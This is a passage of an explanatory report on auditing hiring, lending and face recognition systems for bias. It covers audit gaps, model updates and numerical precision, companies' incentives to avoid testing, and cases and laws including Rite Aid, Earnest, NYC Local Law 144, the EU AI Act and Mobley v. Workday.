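The same model passes the test but fails in use. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, 2025) proves that an auditor's error can grow in proportion to the distance between the test population and the real one. Here, 30% of group A would have to move from one education category to the other to make the two populations match. The model's recommendation rates for those categories differ by 30 percentage points, so the test overstates group A's selection rate by 0.3 × 30, or nine points. Garcia Bourrée also simulated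 testing a model for one American state with census data from another, and even this simple mismatch made the audit less accurate.

A fairness threshold that suits one population may not suit another. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026), which concerns decisions about people in different places, argues that auditors should work out how much disparity a fair system would produce in the population they are auditing, and justify any threshold they borrow from elsewhere.

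To close this gap, an auditor should repeat the test on each job's actual applicants soon after launch and regularly after that. pymetrics said it did this every year and replaced models that failed. Wilson and colleagues thought this was a reasonable safeguard, but it was outside their audit. An audit that relies on repeat tests should include their results.

### Updates after the audit

An audit covers only the version of a system that the auditor saw. Wilson and colleagues made no claims about later products or about models that pymetrics customised for particular clients. This was a serious limit because pymetrics built a new model for each role. The company had more than 600 active client projects between January and October 2020, and the auditors examined seven completed models.

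A small update can make a system that passed an audit fail the same test. If a model selects 50% of group A and 60% of group B, its impact ratio is 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. If retraining lowers group A's rate to 46%, the ratio falls to 0.77. The new model might still be more accurate overall, so the company could see the update as an improvement.

Running the old and new versions on the same records shows how the update changed each group's results, without differences between applicants affecting the comparison. But in the simulations in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), methods that reached firm conclusions more often could also make more mistakes, including reporting that a disparity had shrunk when it hadn't.

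*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers how an auditor could plan for updates. For gaps in selection rates, it relates the number of labelled examples the auditor needs to the range of changes the owner is allowed to make. This is a reason to agree on permitted changes at the start.

A sensible rule would tie each audit certificate to a particular model version, threshold and set of inputs. Changing any of them would suspend the certificate until the auditor had compared the old and new versions on the same records and tested the new one on recent applicants. The certificate should also expire after a fixed period, because the applicants can change even if the model doesn't.

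### Different results from the same model

An audit's verdict can also change when a company moves an unchanged model to a different computing setup. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and rounding can push a score across the threshold and change who gets selected. Companies can save time by rounding to fewer digits. In one of Zhang and Chu's tests, standard 32-bit arithmetic took 3.4 times as much processor time as a common 8-bit setup.

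Zhang and Chu kept the models, records, thresholds and audit code the same and varied the setup. In one test, a 24-billion-parameter language model predicted whether each of 20,000 people in census data had a job. The researchers counted a prediction of "employed" as a selection, and the audit allowed a gap of up to five percentage points between men and women.

| | People selected | Gap between men and women | Result |
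|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit setup | 44.7% | 5.7 points | Fail |
| 8-bit setup | 54.4% | 4.2 points | Pass |
| 8-bit setup, selecting as many people as the 32-bit one | 44.7% | 5.4 points | Fail |

The 8-bit setup passed mainly because it selected more people, which doesn't make it fairer. The 32-bit setup's original failure was also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 4.3 to 7.0 points, so a different sample could have produced a pass.

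This problem seems to affect audit verdicts less often than the others. When Zhang and Chu changed only the arithmetic, at most 41 of a smaller language model's 204,204 decisions changed on any one processor, and no verdict changed in the main tests. No setup changed a result under the four-fifths rule. But the setup can matter more for individuals, since the 8-bit setup changed 3.4% of the larger model's decisions across four tasks.

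Zhang and Chu propose that the auditor list the acceptable setups before testing, run the model at least twice on each, and report the full range of results. The auditor should make the list because a company could otherwise choose whichever setup passes. If the verdict depends on the setup, the auditor should test the one the company will use, and the company should have the system checked again before moving it to new hardware, software or numerical precision.

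## Why do companies fail to test, and do laws make them?

pymetrics tested its models before release and let outsiders examine them. Many companies do neither, even if nobody there wants to discriminate. The staff who could find a fault often have little time to look for it, and a company that looks for bias can lose money by finding it.

### Why checking the data comes last

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who build AI systems in India, East and West Africa and the United States. The interviewees worked in fields such as health, credit and conservation, where bad data can lead to a wrong cancer diagnosis or loan decision. The researchers concluded that data was still the most undervalued part of the work.

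One interview study uses the term "data cascade" for a fault in the data that sets off a chain of later problems. Of the people interviewed, 92% had been through at least one cascade and 45.3% had seen two or more in a single project, according to *Sambasivan et al. 2021 — Data Cascades in High-Stakes AI*, a set of notes on the study. These figures cover data faults of every kind, so they don't show how often the harm fell mainly on one group.

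Repairing data also takes more people than adjusting a model. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* points out that repairs can involve data collectors, annotators, developers, and database, legal and licensing teams. An engineer who suspects that some labels are wrong may need several departments to agree before anyone checks them.

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. They found a mismatch between what product teams needed and what researchers offered. Most interviewees thought data collection was the best place to fix unfairness, while researchers had mostly built tools that adjust a model rather than its data.

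### Who pays for a biased system

A biased system mostly harms the people it rejects, while the company pays for any test. Suppose an employer already uses a hiring model that has a one in five chance of being seriously biased. A test costs $100,000 and repairs cost $500,000. If the model is biased, rejected applicants have a 2% chance of winning a $10 million lawsuit. If the employer tests the model and finds the bias, that chance rises to 10%, because a court can order the employer to hand over the results.

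| Expected cost to the employer | Doesn't test | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test | $0 | $100,000 |
| Repairs | $0 | 20% of $500,000 = $100,000 |
| Lawsuits | 20% × 2% × $10 million = $40,000 | 20% × 10% × $10 million = $200,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | $400,000 |

If a biased model would cost future applicants $5 million in lost pay, the test is worth an average of $1 million to them, but the employer saves $360,000 by not testing.

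There is some evidence that companies reason this way. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring software, suggests that lawyers may advise an employer to break the law's publication rule rather than give evidence to people who might sue. In a companion study, several auditing firms said some clients had paid for a required audit and then declined to publish it. This evidence is second-hand and comes from firms that sell audits, but pymetrics had a similar worry about testing combinations of race and sex.

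A company can avoid much of this problem by testing before launch, when the model hasn't yet rejected anyone. For systems already in use, the law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers run a "privileged" review, which lawyer-client confidentiality may protect. This makes it safer for the company to look for faults, but applicants and regulators may never learn what it finds.

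### When vendor and customer each leave testing to the other

Most employers that use hiring software lease it from a vendor, which trains and maintains the model. According to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor the auditor it hires usually has direct access to the training data. The vendor has that data but may not know how each employer uses the scores or whom the employer hires. The vendor and the employer can therefore each say the other was in a better position to test.

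Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, bought a face recognition system without asking how well it worked. EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023) says the chain used the technology to look for suspected shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. The system compared camera images of people in its stores with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. For most entries, staff had instructions to approach anyone the system matched, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

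In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it and obtained no test results from either vendor. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications. The second vendor's alerts warned that a match was only "probable". Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores but didn't measure how often the alerts were wrong. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk: "media attention and customer acceptance".

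Rite Aid could have used its own logs to find many of the errors, without knowing anyone's race. Over five days, one entry on the watchlist produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Another, which staff in the Bronx had added, produced more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Company policy required staff to record the outcome of every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they did so for only about a third.

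The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid never checked whether errors varied by race or sex. Low-confidence alerts, which were more likely to be wrong, were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in mainly white areas. They were also more common for watchlist entries with typically female names. In one case, staff called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched to a picture of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after another false match.

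Customers were also much more likely to be scanned in areas where white people were not the largest group. These areas had about 20% of Rite Aid's stores but about 60% of the stores with face recognition. Even if the software had been equally accurate for all groups, it would have exposed more customers in these areas to false accusations.

The complaint gives no false positive rate for any racial group, because Rite Aid hadn't kept the records needed to calculate one. It also doesn't describe the vendors' training data. It attributes many of the errors to blurred or badly lit watchlist pictures, so the case is better evidence of the harm from missing tests than of a fault in the training data. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations about face recognition, according to Zboraj's *Rite Aid Banned From Using Facial Recognition as Part of FTC Settlement*, but accepted a five-year ban on using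 the technology.

### Earnest's untested lending models

Earnest, an American student lender, agreed to pay $2.5 million over its lending practices, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains the allegations. Earnest denied them and admitted no wrongdoing.

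The Attorney General alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Its model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard, with variables and weights that staff chose because they thought these would predict default. The company had no firm procedure for checking whether they did. Until 2018, underwriters could also overrule the model, with no written policy on when to do so. Applicants in similar financial positions sometimes got different results, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

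Earnest later built a model for new student loans. The Attorney General alleged that the company designed it at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the model's labels repeated old human judgements.

Earnest's refinancing model included the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Applicants could therefore lose points because of other people's missed payments. According to the Attorney General, this was more likely to happen to Black and Hispanic applicants than to white applicants. Earnest stopped using the variable in September 2017, nearly eight years before the settlement. Until June 2023, the company also automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, without considering whether they could repay.

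The settlement requires these checks:

| What Earnest must check | How |
|---|---|
| Lending models | Fair-lending tests every year, with extra tests after events such as an update, a new model or a credible complaint from an employee |
| Rules that refuse applicants automatically | Fair-lending tests every year, with extra tests after similar events, and a record of each rule's thresholds and results |
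| Underwriters' decisions | A review every year, and controls to stop them overruling a model in a discriminatory way |
| Reasons given to refused applicants | Methods for confirming that the reasons on each notice are accurate |
| Models and data | A yearly inventory of each model's training method, training and test data, settings, dates of use and test results |

Earnest can no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in its models, or automatically reject applicants who lack a green card. It must keep each application's inputs, prediction and outcome, along with the repayment history of approved loans. It must also report to the Attorney General, who can ask for the raw data on Massachusetts customers.

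This is close to a full audit programme, but it sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't specify how to measure the gap. Earnest may run the tests itself, and the repayment records will cover only the people it approves.

### The companies' objections

Companies have reasonable complaints about cost and uncertainty. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to Colorado's plans for regulating automated decisions. The rules were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the final version would appear only shortly before. The state had published no estimate of the cost of compliance. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months after publication, or for the duties to begin in stages.

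Privacy law can also make it hard to collect the data on race or religion needed for a test. A company that has the data may still not know what counts as a pass. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that New York City's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer could pay for an honest audit and later learn that a regulator wanted a different one.

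Employers can also object that software has to be tested for bias when human recruiters don't. *Null Compliance* points out that no law makes employers publish selection rates for decisions made without software. An applicant who avoids a biased model may therefore be judged by a more biased person.

These are good arguments for clear rules, a realistic timetable and some legal protection for companies that report their own faults, but much weaker reasons for not testing at all. Rite Aid could have noticed that a picture from the Bronx was triggering alerts in Los Angeles without a new standard or data on anyone's ethnicity. The comparison with recruiters is also a reason to test both human and automated decisions, as Earnest is now required to do.

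### Internal audits that can stop a release

A company's own auditors can see the training data and test a product before release. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a five-stage procedure for such audits. The auditors first work out what the system is for and whom it could harm. They then map who is building it and how, collect documents such as datasheets and model cards, and test the system for the harms they identified. Finally, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and recommend whether to release, change or abandon the system.

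The auditors should be independent of the team building the product, since that team usually wants to launch on time. Someone also needs the authority to act on a bad result. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, so an internal audit can't replace an outside one.

Earnest's policy included a similar check, requiring written certification to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules. According to the Attorney General, the officer never received any. The settlement creates an oversight team and lets staff report concerns about bias without punishment, but it doesn't expressly give the team power to block a model.

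A stronger rule would block the software's release without a signed test result and give a senior person outside the product team the power to refuse to sign. If an executive overrules the refusal, the company should record who did so and why. The rule should also cover later changes to a system's settings. British police chiefs abandoned a fairer face-search threshold within about a month, after forces complained of losing leads.

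The power to stop a release helps only if the test can detect the fault. pymetrics had that power, but its pre-release test missed disparities among real applicants.

### New York City's audit law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools must hire an independent auditor every year, publish impact ratios by sex and race, and tell applicants about the tool. They don't have to fix or stop using a tool that does badly in the audit.

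For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The final count was 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

The other 95% may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers could use the same model, and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so an outsider can't tell a company that is breaking the law from one that is exempt. The study calls this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the study's questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

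Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Employers may have published only favourable audits. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may simply have stopped using the tool. Pooling results from different jobs could also have hidden failures, as it did in the pymetrics data.

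The audits left out about 20% of the impact ratios because the city lets employers omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing results were for Indigenous groups. These groups may be too small to support a firm conclusion, but leaving them out removes any warning that they need a larger test.

The New York State Comptroller's office examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the state's auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

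All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the review could find faulty audits but not missing ones. The city relied mainly on complaints, which are also unlikely to reveal missing audits because applicants seldom know that software has scored them.

The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints and to get technical help when reviewing audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the violations the state had identified. It said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though with so little checking it would have little evidence either way.

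The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The invented employer saves $360,000 by not testing, so testing would be cheaper only if the chance of paying a full year's fine were above about two in three. If the law stopped audit results from increasing the risk of a lawsuit, a 37% chance would be enough. Under New York's enforcement so far, the chance of paying such a fine has been far below both figures.

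The city has ordered a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees (New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026)). The audit law has so far produced some useful public data and a market for auditors, but there is no good evidence that it has reduced discrimination.

### The EU's postponed duty

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring an audit of the training data. Developers of high-risk systems must use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to prevent or reduce those biases, and identify gaps in it. Because these duties fall on the company that builds the system, the Act avoids the weakness of New York's law, which regulates employers who can't see the data.

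But nobody has to comply yet, because the EU has postponed the duty from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and for longer in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major changes afterwards.

Developers of hiring and credit systems will also mostly assess their own compliance. Regulators will be able to demand the training data, so the law could work well if they use that power often. Article 10 sets no maximum error rate or gap between groups, and much will depend on the delayed technical standards.

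### Colorado and California

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

The new law, which starts on 1 January 2027, is narrower (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It covers software whose output has more than a trivial influence on decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies must tell people that they use such software. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the software's role and let the person ask how to correct inaccurate data. The person can't use this right to change a score or prediction.

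These duties may help someone whose income a lender recorded wrongly, but they won't reveal that a model refuses one group too often, because each person sees only their own case. A company could send every notice correctly without ever comparing its error rates by group.

It is also unclear how strictly Colorado will enforce the law at first. The Attorney General's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw complains that it has neither defined the phrase nor committed itself to the policy. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement has been suspended after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the earlier law. However, the state's draft rules from October still had the January start date.

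California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day and give employers a modest reason to test. Companies must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. An employer can avoid this requirement if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the software works for that purpose "without unlawfully discriminating". To rely on that exception safely, an employer needs evidence that its software meets these conditions. But the rules cover only systems that make decisions without meaningful human involvement, so many hiring tools will fall outside them.

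### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and the 2026 changes to federal credit and hiring rules followed.

The federal retreat gives companies less reason to look for disparities, though it also means a company that finds one has less to fear from federal regulators. If the retreat halved both of the invented employer's lawsuit risks, not testing would still be far cheaper. Its expected cost would fall from $40,000 to $20,000, while the expected cost of testing would fall from $400,000 to $300,000.

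States can fill part of the gap. Massachusetts relied partly on federal credit law in the Earnest case, and some of that argument would be harder to make after the federal rule change of July 2026. But the state also alleged that Earnest's practices were unfair under its own consumer-protection law. The FTC's case against Rite Aid likewise rested on a general ban on unfair practices. Both cases ended in strict terms for the companies, but only after they had used the systems on the public for years.

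### Mobley v. Workday

Federal law still lets workers bring their own disparate-impact claims. The most important current case, against Workday, tests whether a vendor can be responsible for discrimination when its customers make the final hiring decisions. Workday's recruitment software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, according to testimony the plaintiffs cite.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and got none of them, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections, including his, allegedly came within hours. The plaintiffs claim that Workday trains its software on data on employers' existing workforces, which could cause it to repeat past hiring biases. Workday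 disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications.

A hundred rejections may be a sign of bias, but they don't prove it. Workday's customers made more than 27 million job offers in 2024, about 7.6% of the number of applications. If every application had an independent 7.6% chance of success, only about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. But real chances vary widely with a person's qualifications and the jobs they choose, and among millions of applicants, many will be rejected 100 times in a row without any discrimination.

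The judge rejected claims that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims continue. In May 2025 the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) allowed applicants over 40 to pursue the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

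The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring class claims over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two companies built the three disputed features using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim.

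Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applications fail at any employer, so people will report mostly rejections from both kinds even if the software lowers their chances. A useful test would compare selection rates for similar applicants with and without each feature, separately for each group.

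Nobody has published such a comparison, and the evidence in the case may not allow one for age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had to hand over doesn't include applicants' ages. The plaintiffs' lawyers have also been slow. In its *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay*, the court said that two days before a deadline, they appeared to have done little of the necessary evidence-gathering.

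The judge will hear both of Workday's November requests on 9 March 2027. If the group claims survive, vendors will have a much stronger financial reason to test their software and keep the records testing requires. If the claims fail, each applicant may have to show separately that a particular employer switched on a particular feature and that the feature counted against them, which few could afford.
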